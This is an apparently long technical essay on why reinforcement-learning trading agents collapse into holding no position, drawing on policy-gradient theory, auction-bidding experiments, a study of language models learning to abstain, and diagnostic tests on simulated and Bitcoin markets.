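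If the designer counts the value of the final position and doesn't discount rewards, rewarding the agent at every step gives the same total as rewarding it only when it sells, for any sequence of trades. The two rewards therefore have the same best policy. The difference between them is an example of potential-based shaping, which changes when rewards arrive without changing which policies are best. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tried such shaping on PPO agents in a simulated broker's problem with a known solution, and it brought no reliable improvement. Their agents already received a reward at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether shaping would help an agent previously rewarded only when it sold. It does show that PPO can fail even when the reward is correct and arrives promptly.

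In *RL Trading Agent Can't Learn Sensible Behavior*, a user on Hugging Face's forum describes agents that failed to learn to trade on a price that followed a simple sine wave. The posted code charges no trading costs and rewards the agent both while it holds a position and when it sells. The agents kept trading, but they opened and closed positions without regard to the direction of the price, even after as many as 1.5 million training steps.

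## Why an agent that has stopped trading rarely starts again

An agent learns about trading only from the trades it makes. Early losses can push it towards staying flat, and as its trades become rarer, it learns more slowly, sometimes so slowly that it doesn't trade regularly again before training ends. It can still recover in principle, because its policy normally keeps a small probability of trading.

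### The shrinking gradient

Suppose the agent either trades or stays flat, trades with probability p, and earns m more on average when it trades. Its expected reward is pm. A policy network doesn't set p directly. It produces a number v, the logit, and converts it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The gradient, which is the rate at which the expected reward rises with v, is

p(1 − p)m

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that an action's gradient is its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Here that difference is m − pm.

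Even if trading is very profitable, the gradient is close to zero when the agent hardly trades. For small p, the average wait between trades, 1/p, shortens by about ηm with each update, where η is the learning rate. Going from one trade in 1,000 steps to one in 100 therefore takes about ten times as long as going from one in 100 to one in 10. The table assumes exact gradients for the recovery time and batches of 2,048 steps for the last two columns:

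| Trading probability p | Gradient | Updates to reach 50%, in multiples of 1/(ηm) | Trades per batch | Chance of a batch with no trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09m | 13 | 205 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01m | 108 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.001m | 1,013 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001m | 10,017 | 0.2 | 81% |

Mei and colleagues illustrate the delay with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which for a trading agent would correspond to a good trade, staying flat and a bad trade. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to leave the second-best action. After the swap, "flat" and "good trade" both earn more than the initial average of about 0.15, but "flat" starts out five times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. Once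 the agent mostly stays flat, its average reward is about 0.9, and the good trade's advantage has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.1.

That example has no noise, and the policy does escape in the end. Mei and colleagues prove that it always will if the gradients are exact and training can start in every state, but escaping can take a very long time. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct problems where the number of updates grows as the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). This happens even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. They designed these problems to show how slow the method can be, so the result isn't an estimate of how long a trading agent would take.

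### Two trades per update

In practice the agent has to estimate the gradient from the actions it takes. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the update for a single action. If the agent trades and receives R, the logit for trading changes by η(1 − p)(R − B), where p is the probability of trading and B is a baseline, such as the critic's predicted reward. If the agent stays flat and the baseline is zero, nothing changes. With the same baseline and a small p, a trade changes the logit by almost η times its full profit or loss, but these updates are rare because the agent seldom trades.

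At p = 0.1%, a batch of 2,048 steps contains about two trades. If trades earn 1 bp on average with a standard deviation of 20 bp, the average of two trades is negative 47% of the time, so nearly half of these updates push the policy the wrong way. Distinguishing a 1 bp average from zero takes about 1,600 trades, which at this rate would require about 780 updates, or 1.6 million steps. Zeng and colleagues' main runs had 30 updates. An agent trading at this rate throughout such a run would make about 61 trades, and the average of those trades would still be negative about 35% of the time.

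The agent adjusts after each trade instead of waiting for 1,600, and its updates are right on average. But a loss affects the policy for longer than a gain, because it lowers the probability of trading and so delays the next trade that could correct it. This is the hot stove effect again, acting through the policy's probabilities. Suppose the learning rate makes a 20 bp result move the logit by 0.5. A 20 bp gain then raises p from 0.1% to 0.16%, and the next trade comes about 600 steps later on average. A 20 bp loss lowers p to 0.06%, and the average wait is about 1,650 steps.

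The baseline can also keep an agent from trading. According to *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), a low baseline makes a learner more likely to repeat the action it has just taken, while a high one makes it more likely to try something else. A flat step earns zero, so if the critic still predicts the 2 bp loss per step that random trading used to bring, every flat step comes out 2 bp better than predicted, and the update makes staying flat more likely. With a baseline of +2 bp, the same step would come out 2 bp worse, and the update would make trading more likely. A fixed baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can change which policy a particular run learns.

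Natural policy gradient, a variant of the method, removes the factor p from the exact gradient, so rare actions recover faster. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that with sampled actions, however, these faster updates can make the agent keep choosing one inferior action and never try the others again. If that action were staying flat, the agent would never resume trading, rather than just being slow to do so. PPO uses a different update, so the proof doesn't settle whether PPO agents can get stuck permanently.

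### Bidders that stop winning

*Zero Collapse*, by Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, shows what this can look like in training. Their agent bids in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each episode has five auctions against a rival that always bids 5. The agent pays for each win immediately but receives the value of everything it has won only at the end of the episode. In the case they examine most closely, each win is worth 10, so a bid of 10 earns nothing, a bid just above 5 earns almost 5, and any lower bid loses and earns nothing. The highest possible total is 25.

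The best bid is therefore right beside the threshold where the reward drops to zero. The agent started with bids of around 10, so it won at first and could learn to bid less. If an update then moved most of its bids below 5, it stopped winning. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, multiplies each action's update by the total reward that followed. When every episode in a batch earns zero, the update is also zero, and the agent's policy doesn't change until it happens to bid high enough to win.

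With fixed learning rates, none of the 18 REINFORCE runs ended with a high reward, which Kumar and colleagues define as an average of at least 5 over the last 100 updates. The clearest collapses came from an actor-critic agent at the middle of three learning rates. In all three runs, its reward rose substantially, then fell to almost zero and stayed there for the rest of the 500 updates. At the lowest rate, the agent didn't collapse, but it learned so slowly that it may not have come close to the threshold.

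They then tried several remedies. Each figure below is the number of runs, out of nine, that ended with a high reward:

| Treatment | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with a baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Smooth outputs | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Step-size control | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Both | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The nine runs cover three settings with three random seeds each. The settings differ between treatments, and the runs with step-size control were twice as long, so small differences in the table mean little.

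Step-size control limits how far the network's parameters can move in one update, so a single large gradient near the threshold is less likely to push the bids far below it. Step-size control also enlarges updates when the gradient is small, which partly offsets the shrinking described above, but it has no effect when the gradient is exactly zero.

The original network used ReLU output units, which return zero for any negative input. Their gradient is also zero there, so training can't adjust the network through them. Softplus units, log(1 + eᶻ), avoid this problem because their gradient is never zero. However, all six actor-critic agents with softplus outputs still collapsed in longer runs at two higher learning rates.

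With the original outputs and fixed learning rates, adding a learned baseline did not change the number of successful runs. With smooth outputs, it made rewards steadier at one learning rate, but at a rate ten times higher, runs failed with or without it. With a baseline, losing bids can count as worse than expected, which helps while the batch still contains some winning bids for comparison. Once the batch has none, the baseline can't reliably steer the policy back toward winning bids.

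The starting policy mattered as much as any of these. With an ordinary random start, 23 of 27 runs earned exactly zero from the first update to the last, because the agent never won an auction to learn from. Starting with bids near 10 solved that problem but didn't prevent later collapse, as the fixed-rate runs show.

### When the critic points the wrong way

Step-size control and smooth outputs together still left five of the nine actor-critic runs collapsing after they had improved. To find out why, Kumar and colleagues reran one of the fixed-rate agents and examined its critic shortly before the point where the original run had collapsed. They chose a state in which the agent had already won one auction and had two left. They then calculated what each bid was really worth, assuming that the agent followed its current policy afterwards:

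| Bid | Payment now | True later reward | True total | Critic's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | about 0 |
| Just above 5 | −5 | 20 | 15 | about −5 |

The critic's value estimates included the payment but almost none of the later reward, so they ranked losing above winning. Smaller updates would only have moved the policy more slowly in the wrong direction. A trading agent's critic could have the same error, because the agent pays the cost of a trade immediately and collects most of the return later.

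It is less clear whether the critic's error started the collapse. The true later reward after losing was about 10.01, of which 10 was for the auction the agent had already won. That leaves an expected reward of only about 0.01 from the final auction, so the policy had already almost stopped winning in that state. The critic's error may have caused this, or the critic may have become less accurate because wins had become rare. The test also covers only one state in one run.

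There is some evidence of similar behaviour in trading. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) describes REINFORCE agents that learned to hold no position in two cryptocurrencies, AAVE and SUI. It attributes this to a strong volatility penalty and treats it as a failed solution. But the study used only one training run per configuration. Holding no position may also have been the best policy under the agents' reward, since a strong enough penalty can make it so.

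### Language models that learn to abstain

The most detailed theory of this kind of collapse comes from work on training language models to admit when they don't know something. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this reward, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% when λ = 4.5.

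In their model, training adjusts a logit v that determines the probability p of answering. The reward's gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), just as it does for the trading agent. Language-model training usually also includes a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model, which ought to stop the model from drifting into silence. But Che and colleagues show that the anchor's pull on v is

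βp(1 − p)(v − v₀)

where β is the anchor's strength and v₀ the original logit. The pull contains the same vanishing factor. If the model originally answered 88% of the time, the anchor pulls more than 50 times harder when p is 50% than when it is 0.1%, even though the model has drifted much further in the second case.

In their theory, collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose reward on average, abstaining must be an action the model can take during training, and different questions must share parameters whose output is bounded. Suppose the model has 90% accuracy on the easiest 20% of questions and 25% accuracy on the harder 80%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses λ = 4.5, answering earns 0.45 on the easier questions and −3.13 on the harder ones, an average of −2.41. Training therefore moves a parameter shared by all the questions towards abstaining,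 so the model also abstains on the easier questions, where answering is profitable.

If each question had its own logit, that logit would settle at v₀ + m/β, where m is the average gain from answering the question. With a weak anchor, the model would answer questions with positive m and abstain on those with negative m, so harder questions couldn't make it abstain on easier ones. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the sampling problem remains.

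As the model answers less often, its average reward improves. For a single type of question that loses |m| on average when answered, with p the probability of answering, 1/p grows by about |m| per unit of training time t, so the expected loss, p|m|, shrinks like 1/t. Che and colleagues prove that the same law holds approximately for a mixture of questions, under conditions that a designer can check during training. Until late in the collapse, the loss lies between constant multiples of 1/t and 1/(t log² t). In their simulation it was about 0.007 at t = 100 and 0.0005 at t = 1,000. Anyone who watched only the average reward would see it rise smoothly towards zero. Mohl and colleagues' market makers similarly lost less as they traded less.

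### Ten updates to silence

Che and colleagues tested the theory on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. Of the training questions, 80% were ones it usually got wrong and 20% were ones it nearly always got right. They measured how willing it was to answer 500 other questions that it could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates, and to 0.002% or less by update 8,000. The model had kept its knowledge, since it was still right about 95% of the time when they forced it to answer.

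A control experiment removed the reward signal from the harder questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the reward signal from the harder questions had made the agent stop answering the easier ones in the main runs. At the end of the main runs, the reward's gradient on a test batch was zero and the anchor's was almost zero. In the control, the reward's gradient had a size of 108.

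A version with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten updates, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 more. It recovered some time between updates 6,310 and 7,943 and was back to 100% by the end, though a designer who had stopped training at update 6,000 would have seen no sign of this. This was a single run, but it agrees with the theory, in which silence lasts a long time and eventually ends.

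Che and colleagues' repair is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the gradient for the confidence is 2(q − c), which doesn't depend on how often the model would choose to answer. After training, the designer compares c with the threshold of 82% and withholds answers that fall below it. The weight α must be above 1, because otherwise the model could raise its score by giving worse answers and reporting honestly that they were bad.

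With this fix, the smaller model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended up answering 98% with 94% accuracy, again in a single run. Other researchers have trained models on the original type of reward without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues point out that these studies used λ = 1, and that their training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything earned a positive reward on average.

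### How far this applies to trading

A trading agent often meets the conditions for this collapse. Staying flat earns zero, random trading loses money on average, and a neural network uses many of the same parameters for strong and weak signals. The network could therefore learn from states where trading loses money to stay flat in states where trading would be profitable. QuantJourney's agents couldn't have stopped trading for this reason, because their table of 27 states has no shared parameters. They also used Q-learning, which the theory doesn't cover.

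No one has proved the 1/t law for trading agents, and several of its assumptions may fail. A trading agent's gain from buying depends on what it does next, unlike the gain from answering in Che and colleagues' model, which makes one decision per question. If the agent usually goes flat, m can be negative even when buying and holding would be profitable. The gradient is then small and also points towards less trading.

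Recovery also depends on whether the policy's output is bounded. In Che and colleagues' simulations, a policy with an unbounded output recovered fully after about 10,000 units of training time, while in one setting the bounded version still answered nothing after ten million. Trading networks commonly have unbounded logits, so they may recover sooner, but trading rewards are much noisier than right and wrong answers, which could slow recovery. The theory also doesn't cover PPO's clipping. Most trading agents start from a random network and have no anchor, so the theory's most surprising result, that the anchor fails along with the reward, mostly doesn't apply to them.

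Another finding by Che and colleagues may be more relevant. Some methods rescale rewards within a group of attempts at the same question by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If only one attempt in a group of G gives an answer, its rescaled reward is √(G − 1) when right and −√(G − 1) when wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. Many PPO implementations rescale advantages within a batch similarly. If a batch of 64 steps contained one trade, and the other 63 steps had an advantage of zero, any profit would count as +7.9 and any loss as −7.9. A trade that gains 10 bp 30% of the time and loses 2 bp otherwise earns 1.6 bp on average, but the agent would learn to avoid it because gains and losses would count equally and the trade usually loses.

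The repair would be easiest to copy for an agent trained on historical prices. The designer could train a network to forecast returns at every step, whether or not the agent trades, and apply the trading cost only when deciding whether to act. The forecast must cover the whole time the agent would hold the position, or the agent will reject trades that take several steps to become profitable. The repair would be harder to copy for a market maker, which can observe what its fills are worth only if its quotes attract some. Che and colleagues did not test any of this.

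### What an entropy bonus can do

An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward, where the temperature τ sets its strength. Mei and colleagues show that in the simplest case, with a single state, the best policy under this reward gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the action's reward. An agent that can trade or stay flat should then trade with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m/τ)), which is never zero. Suppose one agent is always offered a trade that gains 1 bp after costs and another is always offered one that loses 2 bp:

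| Temperature τ | Probability of the good trade | Probability of the bad trade | Bad trades per 2,048 steps | Average loss per step from bad trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bp | 62% | 27% | 551 | 0.54 bp |
| 1 bp | 73% | 12% | 244 | 0.24 bp |
| 0.5 bp | 88% | 1.8% | 37 | 0.04 bp |
| 0.2 bp | 99.3% | 0.005% | 0.1 | 0.0001 bp |

A bonus large enough to ensure frequent trading causes the agent to make many bad trades and miss good ones. A bonus set at 0.2 bp costs almost nothing, but an agent that estimates a loss of 2 bp from trading would then trade only about once in 22,000 steps. If that estimate is wrong, the agent will take a very long time to correct it.

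The bonus also weakens as the agent stops trading. Its pull on the logit is −τp(1 − p)v, which contains the same factor, p(1 − p), that shrinks the reward's pull. At p = 0.1%, the bonus's pull is nearly 30 times weaker than at 10%, so raising the bonus after the agent has stopped trading may take many updates to have an effect. Che and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL anchor avoids this problem, because the anchor's pull then stays roughly constant as p approaches zero. The reversed anchor keeps p above a minimum proportional to β, whereas the minimum under the usual anchor can be as low as 10⁻¹³ at β = 0.01.

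*Long-MDR* (2026) trains language-model agents to do research. When entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped improving, training resumes from a checkpoint saved before the policy collapsed, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. A trading agent that has correctly learned to hold no position would show the same falling entropy and level reward, so these signs can't establish that its inaction is a mistake.

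Even when the bonus keeps an agent trading, the trades are random and the agent may learn little from them. Mei and colleagues note that the bonus ignores uncertainty. It encourages two trades with the same estimated reward equally, even if the agent has tried one five times and the other 5,000 times. It also doesn't encourage the agent to hold what it buys, so most of the extra trades will be quick round trips that lose money even when the signal is good.

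Zhao, Tse and Zheng (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Speculative Trading under Exploratory Framework*, work out how an entropy bonus affects an agent that decides when to open and close a position. The agent chooses its rate of entering a trade, up to some maximum, and the bonus rewards it for spreading its choice over many rates. If opening the position would neither gain nor lose value, the best policy under the bonus still enters at half the maximum rate on average. If opening it would lose value, their formula gives an average rate of roughly τ divided by the loss when the temperature τ is low. Halving the temperature therefore halves the rate of bad entries, whereas in the table above it reduces them by much more. How much random trading a bonus causes thus depends on how the designer lets the agent randomise.

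This randomness reduces what the agent can earn, because a mixture of entering and waiting can't be worth more than the better of the two. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss disappears as the temperature falls to zero, and find in simulated pairs trading that a high temperature makes the agent explore too much and use too little of what it has learned. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a related problem in language models, where noise overwhelms the gradient when entropy is too high.

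Mei and colleagues suggest using the bonus at first and switching it off once the best action has become the most likely one. With exact gradients, the policy then converges to the best action without the lasting bias. With noisy trading returns, the wrong action may be the most likely one when the bonus is switched off. If that action is staying flat, the agent loses much of what was keeping it trading.

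## How to tell justified inaction from failed learning

An agent that never takes a position has zero return and zero turnover, whether the market offers no signal worth the cost of trading, the agent cannot observe the signal, or its training has collapsed. To find out which is the cause, a researcher has to change the signal, the costs, the agent's information or its later decisions, and see what difference that makes.

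Holding no position is weak evidence that an agent failed to learn. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* treats its agents that ended up holding no AAVE or SUI as failures, but its own price data make their inaction look reasonable. The two-hour variance ratio, which is the variance of two-hour returns divided by twice the variance of one-hour returns, exceeds 1 when price moves tend to continue. It was 1.017 for AAVE and 1.010 for SUI, neither significantly different from 1. AAVE's hourly returns had a standard deviation of 106 bp, so a typical move in one hour predicted a move of less than 2 bp in the next.

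But the agents also observed momentum, drawdowns and the returns of other currencies, any of which might have predicted more. A deep Q-learning agent with the same reward kept trading AAVE. If its total reward on new data was above zero, the flat agent missed a better policy than not trading, but the study doesn't report that total.

### A market with a known best policy

In their September 2026 audit, Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a market in which they could calculate what an agent should do. At each step, a signal keeps 90% of its previous value and receives a random shock. The next return is the sum of a part that the signal predicts and a noise part with the same standard deviation, which makes the signal far stronger than most real ones. If that standard deviation is 1, the expected return averages 0.80 per step in absolute value, and trading one unit costs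 1.20. There is no risk penalty.

The audit compared 50 trained PPO agents with a reference policy, which was built by dividing the signal's range into 101 bands and calculating the long-run value of each position in each band. "No trade" means keeping the current position, so an agent that stays long while the signal turns sharply negative counts as inactive. The results therefore don't show how many agents ended up in cash.

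When the agents observed the signal exactly, 11 of the 50 were falsely inactive. These 11 fell short of the reference by 0.356 per step, compared with 0.030 for the other 39. The signal was visible and worth trading, so training had failed for the inactive agents.

The count of 11 depends partly on the cutoff, which was a tenth of the available advantage. When Zeng and colleagues raised it to a fifth and weighted all positions equally, only one agent remained. But all 11 remained when they weighted each state by how often the agent visited it, which is the more relevant measure of how much the agent lost by not trading.

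### Four tests of an inactive agent

Zeng and colleagues then made the problem harder by adding noise to the agents' readings of the signal. In the main comparison, the noise had the same standard deviation as the signal. Each agent saw only the latest reading and its own position, while the reference could use every past reading. They put the agents through four tests:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
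| The agent's choices against the full reference, in the states the agent visits | 49 of 50 agents falsely inactive |
| The agent's choices against the reference's values, averaged over everything the agent can't distinguish | 38 of 50 falsely inactive |
| One recommended trade, after which the agent's old policy resumes | 99.3% of the missed advantage reverses |
| The recommended rule at every step | All 50 earn more, by an average of 0.245 per step |

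The second comparison matters because the full reference may include trades that the agent had no way to identify. Similarly, a market maker that observes too little can't tell good moments to quote from bad ones. Averaging removed 11 agents from the list and about a third of the average disagreement with the reference (0.099 out of 0.293). The other two thirds remained after Zeng and colleagues allowed for what the agents could see.

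The last two results seem to contradict each other, because almost none of the recommended trades made money on their own, yet every agent did better by following the recommendations.

### Why one trade loses and a new rule gains

The difference comes from what the agent does after it buys, as in the earlier example of a fading signal. In this market, an agent with no position that buys a unit on an expected return of average size loses 1.60 if its old policy sells at the next step, but gains about 4.9 if it holds the unit while the signal fades. A test that changes only the purchase measures the 1.60 loss, while a test that replaces the whole rule measures something closer to the 4.9 gain.

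If the agents had simply held their positions under the old policies, they would have kept the extra unit too, and the isolated purchase would usually have been profitable. The reversal of 99.3% therefore suggests that the agents soon undid the trade. They were inactive in the states where the reference would have traded, but they did trade in the states that the purchase would have led to.

DeWeese and Qu (2026) explain in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* why training can leave an agent in this position. If a policy takes a new action with a tiny probability d at each step, the probability of taking it twice is of order d², too small to affect the gradient. The gradient therefore reflects the effect of changing one action and then returning to the old policy.

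Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem illustrates this. The agent incurs a cost to reach the state on the right, where staying costs nothing. With a discount factor of 0.8, always staying on the left has a total discounted cost of 5. Moving right for one period and then returning raises the total to 6.8. The total is 5.84 with two periods on the right, 5.07 with three and 4.46 with four. Moving right therefore lowers the total only if the agent stays there for at least four periods, and the gradient doesn't account for staying that long.

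Exact policy iteration is guaranteed to escape this trap when the agent observes the full state, but not when it can't tell some states apart. *The act of remembering* (2020) points out that changing the agent's response to an observation also changes which hidden states are likely when it sees that observation. Values calculated under the old policy are then reliable only for small changes to it.

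Zeng and colleagues tried two other replacement rules. One chose the best action at each reading, assuming the old policy would make all later decisions. It improved all 50 agents, but only by 0.024 per step, a tenth of the gain from the recommended rule. The other averaged the reference's values with the same weights for every agent, rather than weighting them by the states each agent visited. It gained 0.200 on average but improved only 39 of the 50 agents, so deriving a rule from the best policy doesn't guarantee that it helps every agent.

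The recommended rule used only the reading and the position, which the agents also observed, so they could have followed it. Its success shows that they could have earned more. But it changed their decisions in every state, including those where they were already trading, so some of the 0.245 may have come from better trades rather than less inaction.

### Missing information and unused information

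An agent that sees one noisy reading at a time might be inactive because it has too little information about the signal. To test this, Zeng and colleagues gave some agents the output of a Kalman filter, which estimates the signal by combining each new reading with a forecast from earlier ones. At this noise level, the filter gives the new reading about 30% of the weight. A single reading explains half of the variation in the signal, and the filter's estimate explains about 70%. Other agents received the last eight readings unfiltered.

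| What the agent observes, besides its position | Falsely inactive | Average missed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The latest reading | 49 of 50 | 0.243 |
| The last eight readings | 38 of 50 | 0.252 |
| The filter's estimate | 23 of 50 | 0.127 |

The filter halved the missed advantage. Agents that used it traded more than those with a single reading (0.076 units per step compared with 0.052) and earned 0.133 more per step after costs, so the inaction had been partly due to a lack of information.

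The agents with eight readings had nearly the same information as the filter, which cuts the weight on each reading by about 37% per step and so hardly uses anything older. Yet they missed as much advantage as agents with a single reading, so they evidently failed to learn how to combine the readings. Counting inactive agents can also be misleading, because the count fell from 49 to 38 while the average cost of their inaction stayed about the same.

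Longer training didn't make up for the lack of a filter either. After 256,000 training steps instead of 61,440, filtered agents still earned 0.130 more per step than agents with a single reading. 23 filtered agents remained falsely inactive, although the filter's estimate contained all the information in past readings that was relevant to the decision.

To check that their measures could separate missing information from poor decisions, Zeng and colleagues deliberately damaged good policies. When they hid past readings from a policy that otherwise chose well, the measure of missing information rose to 0.180 and the measure of poor decisions stayed at zero. When they forced a fully informed policy not to trade, the measure of missing information was zero and the measure of poor decisions rose to 0.492.

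Wong and Campajola separated similar causes in their simulated broker's problem, although their PPO agents traded badly rather than too little. They first trained the same kind of network directly on the correct trading speeds, which ranged from −100 to 100. Its typical error was 2.3, compared with 5.5 for PPO in the same market, so the network was large enough to do better than PPO did. However, that market had no random customer orders, and PPO did much worse when the market included them.

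They then checked whether the agents had enough information when some of the market's variables were hidden. A controller that estimated those variables from the broker's own history earned 0.1297, close to the reference's 0.1303. PPO agents that could observe the same market data lost more than 21.

The critic was a more likely cause. Wong and Campajola took 120 pairs of nearby actions and ran simulations to find which action in each pair was better. The critic's ranking matched the simulations in 51.7% of cases, barely better than chance, although its predictions explained about 93% of the variation in returns between states. A critic can therefore look accurate in the usual training statistics and still not help the agent decide whether to trade.

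### A Bitcoin test in which staying flat would have earned zero

Zeng and colleagues also tested a replacement rule on real prices, where no one can calculate the best policy. They trained 50 PPO agents on minute-by-minute Bitcoin data from 2021 to 2023, with a cost of 1.5 bp per unit traded, then froze them. The rule took over when an agent was more than 90% likely to keep its position and recent trading leaned heavily towards buyers or sellers. It took a position in that direction, held it for 60 minutes and returned control to the agent. They chose the threshold and the holding time on data from 2024 and tested the rule on 2025.

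The rule improved the average daily result by 135 bp and helped 46 of the 50 agents. The entire gain came from trading costs, which fell by 138.7 bp a day, while profit before costs fell by 3.7 bp. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the agents had been missing good trades. At 1.5 bp per unit, the drop in costs means they traded about 92 fewer units a day. The original agents were trading far too much, and the rule probably helped by making them keep their positions unchanged for an hour at a time.

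Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate the effect of choosing a direction from the effect of forced holding. Making the agents hold their current position for 60 minutes would separate the two. They also report only how much the agents' results changed, not the results themselves, so the modified agents may still have lost money. An agent that held no position throughout 2025 would have earned zero and might have beaten them all.

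### One learner in two markets

In an August 2026 tutorial, QuantJourney ran the same Q-learning program on an artificial market and a real one. At each step, the artificial price moves 5% of the way back to 100, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. The agent trained on 3,000 prices, with a cost of 1 bp per unit, and made a 32.5% profit on the next 1,000.

For Bitcoin, QuantJourney used 20,000 prices at 15-minute intervals and kept the last quarter, from 31 May to 22 July 2026, for testing. At a cost of 2 basis points, nine of the ten agents never traded in that period.

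The profit on artificial prices makes a simple bug an unlikely explanation for the idle agents, but the artificial signal was very easy to exploit. The price is typically about 3.2 away from 100, and at that distance the expected return over the next step is about 16 bp, eight times the cost of buying and selling. An agent can therefore profit even if it always sells after one step, so the test doesn't show whether the program can learn a trade that is profitable only if held for longer.

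The one agent that did trade on Bitcoin suggests that this matters. QuantJourney's count of 680 trades is the number of units traded. The agent held a position on 340 of 4,949 steps (6.87%), so it traded two units for every step in the market, which means it held each position for only one step. It lost 5.7% after costs of 13.6%, so it must have made almost 8% before costs. That is about 2.3 bp per position, compared with the 4 bp it cost to open and close one.

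This profit may be luck. The published Sharpe ratio implies that each position's return had a standard deviation of about 25 bp, which puts the average of 2.3 bp about 1.7 standard errors above zero. But there could also be a weak signal that would cover its trading costs if the agent held each position for an hour or two, which was not tested with any of the ten agents.

The program could also have missed a weak signal. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, each estimate is about as noisy as an average of 19 trials, however long training lasts. If single returns have a standard deviation of 25 bp, the estimate's standard deviation is nearly 6 bp, even before adding the uncertainty about later steps. The estimate for a trade that gains 2 bp on average could easily be negative, and the agent would then make that trade only when exploring at random.

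The evidence also doesn't rule out tie-breaking as the cause of the inaction. All of the program's value estimates start at zero, and when several actions tie for the highest value, it picks the first in the list, which is flat. An agent that had learned nothing would therefore also make no trades. Ties probably had little effect here, because each agent took roughly 820,000 random actions during training, spread over only 27 states. QuantJourney could check this by printing the estimates or breaking ties at random.

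QuantJourney also writes that the agents "churn thousands of trades" on Bitcoin when trading is free, but gives no results and lists this run among the experiments for readers to try. Even if they do, heavy trading wouldn't show that they had found a signal. When trading is free and returns are unpredictable, long, short and flat are all worth about the same, so the agent picks between them based on random errors in its estimates. A better test is whether the agents make money before costs on prices they haven't seen.

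### A sequence of tests for an inactive agent

A designer can begin by planting a signal of known strength in artificial prices and training the agent on them. MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) did this in *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, with a program that either holds a default portfolio or tilts it with or against a forecast. On real shares, the program kept to the default in 62% of decisions. They note that they couldn't tell from real data whether it was too strict, because none of their real forecasts was informative.

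On artificial prices with no signal, the program abstained 97.7% of the time. With planted signals of strength 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, the program abstained 35.4%, 33.2% and 32.0% of the time. The signal was useless by design for a third of each run, and most of the abstention fell there, so the program was responding sensibly. But it traded even on the weakest signal, so the test doesn't show how weak a signal it would miss. The program also learns from the results of all three choices at every decision, which most trading agents can't do.

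The planted signal should be as noisy as a real one. In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, agents facing proportional costs scored an average of 0.241, close to the benchmark's 0.254, when their rewards contained only the predictable part of the return. With noise ten times as large as the signal, the average fell to 0.181 and the worst of the 16 agents scored 0.135.

The next step is to train the agent on the real market with no trading costs. If it earns money on new data, there is a signal and the costs explain the inaction. If it trades without earning anything, the signal is absent or the agent can't find it. If it still doesn't trade, the designer should look for a risk penalty, a tie or a bug. Removing fees isn't enough for a market maker, which can still lose money to adverse selection.

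Training an ordinary prediction model is a quick way to check for a signal independently of the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets MetaTrader 5*, Tuna describes spending months tuning a PPO agent to trade gold before running such a check. The model had to predict whether the price would first rise or fall by a set amount. Tuna first confirmed that it could find a planted pattern and that it found nothing in a random walk. On the gold data it scored 0.509, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and changing the horizon or adding other markets never raised the score above 0.517. A low score doesn't rule out a signal that appears only rarely, because the score averages over all the labelled price moves.

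If costs seem to explain the inaction, the designer can raise them gradually from zero and retrain the agent each time. Retraining is essential because it shows the cost at which the agent stops trading. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues instead recalculated the results of fixed trades at costs from 0 to 100 bp, which shows only what those trades would have earned.

When the signal is planted, the cost at which an agent stops trading helps show whether its inaction is justified. In the earlier example of a fading signal that starts at 1 bp, trading is profitable as long as the cost is below about 5 bp. An agent that stops at around 0.5 bp has probably learned to sell at the next step whatever it buys. QuantJourney suggests raising the cost to 5 bp and then 20 bp on the artificial prices, and expects the agent to trade less and less. At 20 bp, buying and selling costs 40 bp, which is more than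 the typical 16 bp return from a single step. But holding a position until the price reverts returns roughly 270 bp in total after discounting, so an agent that stopped trading at 20 bp would almost certainly be making a mistake.

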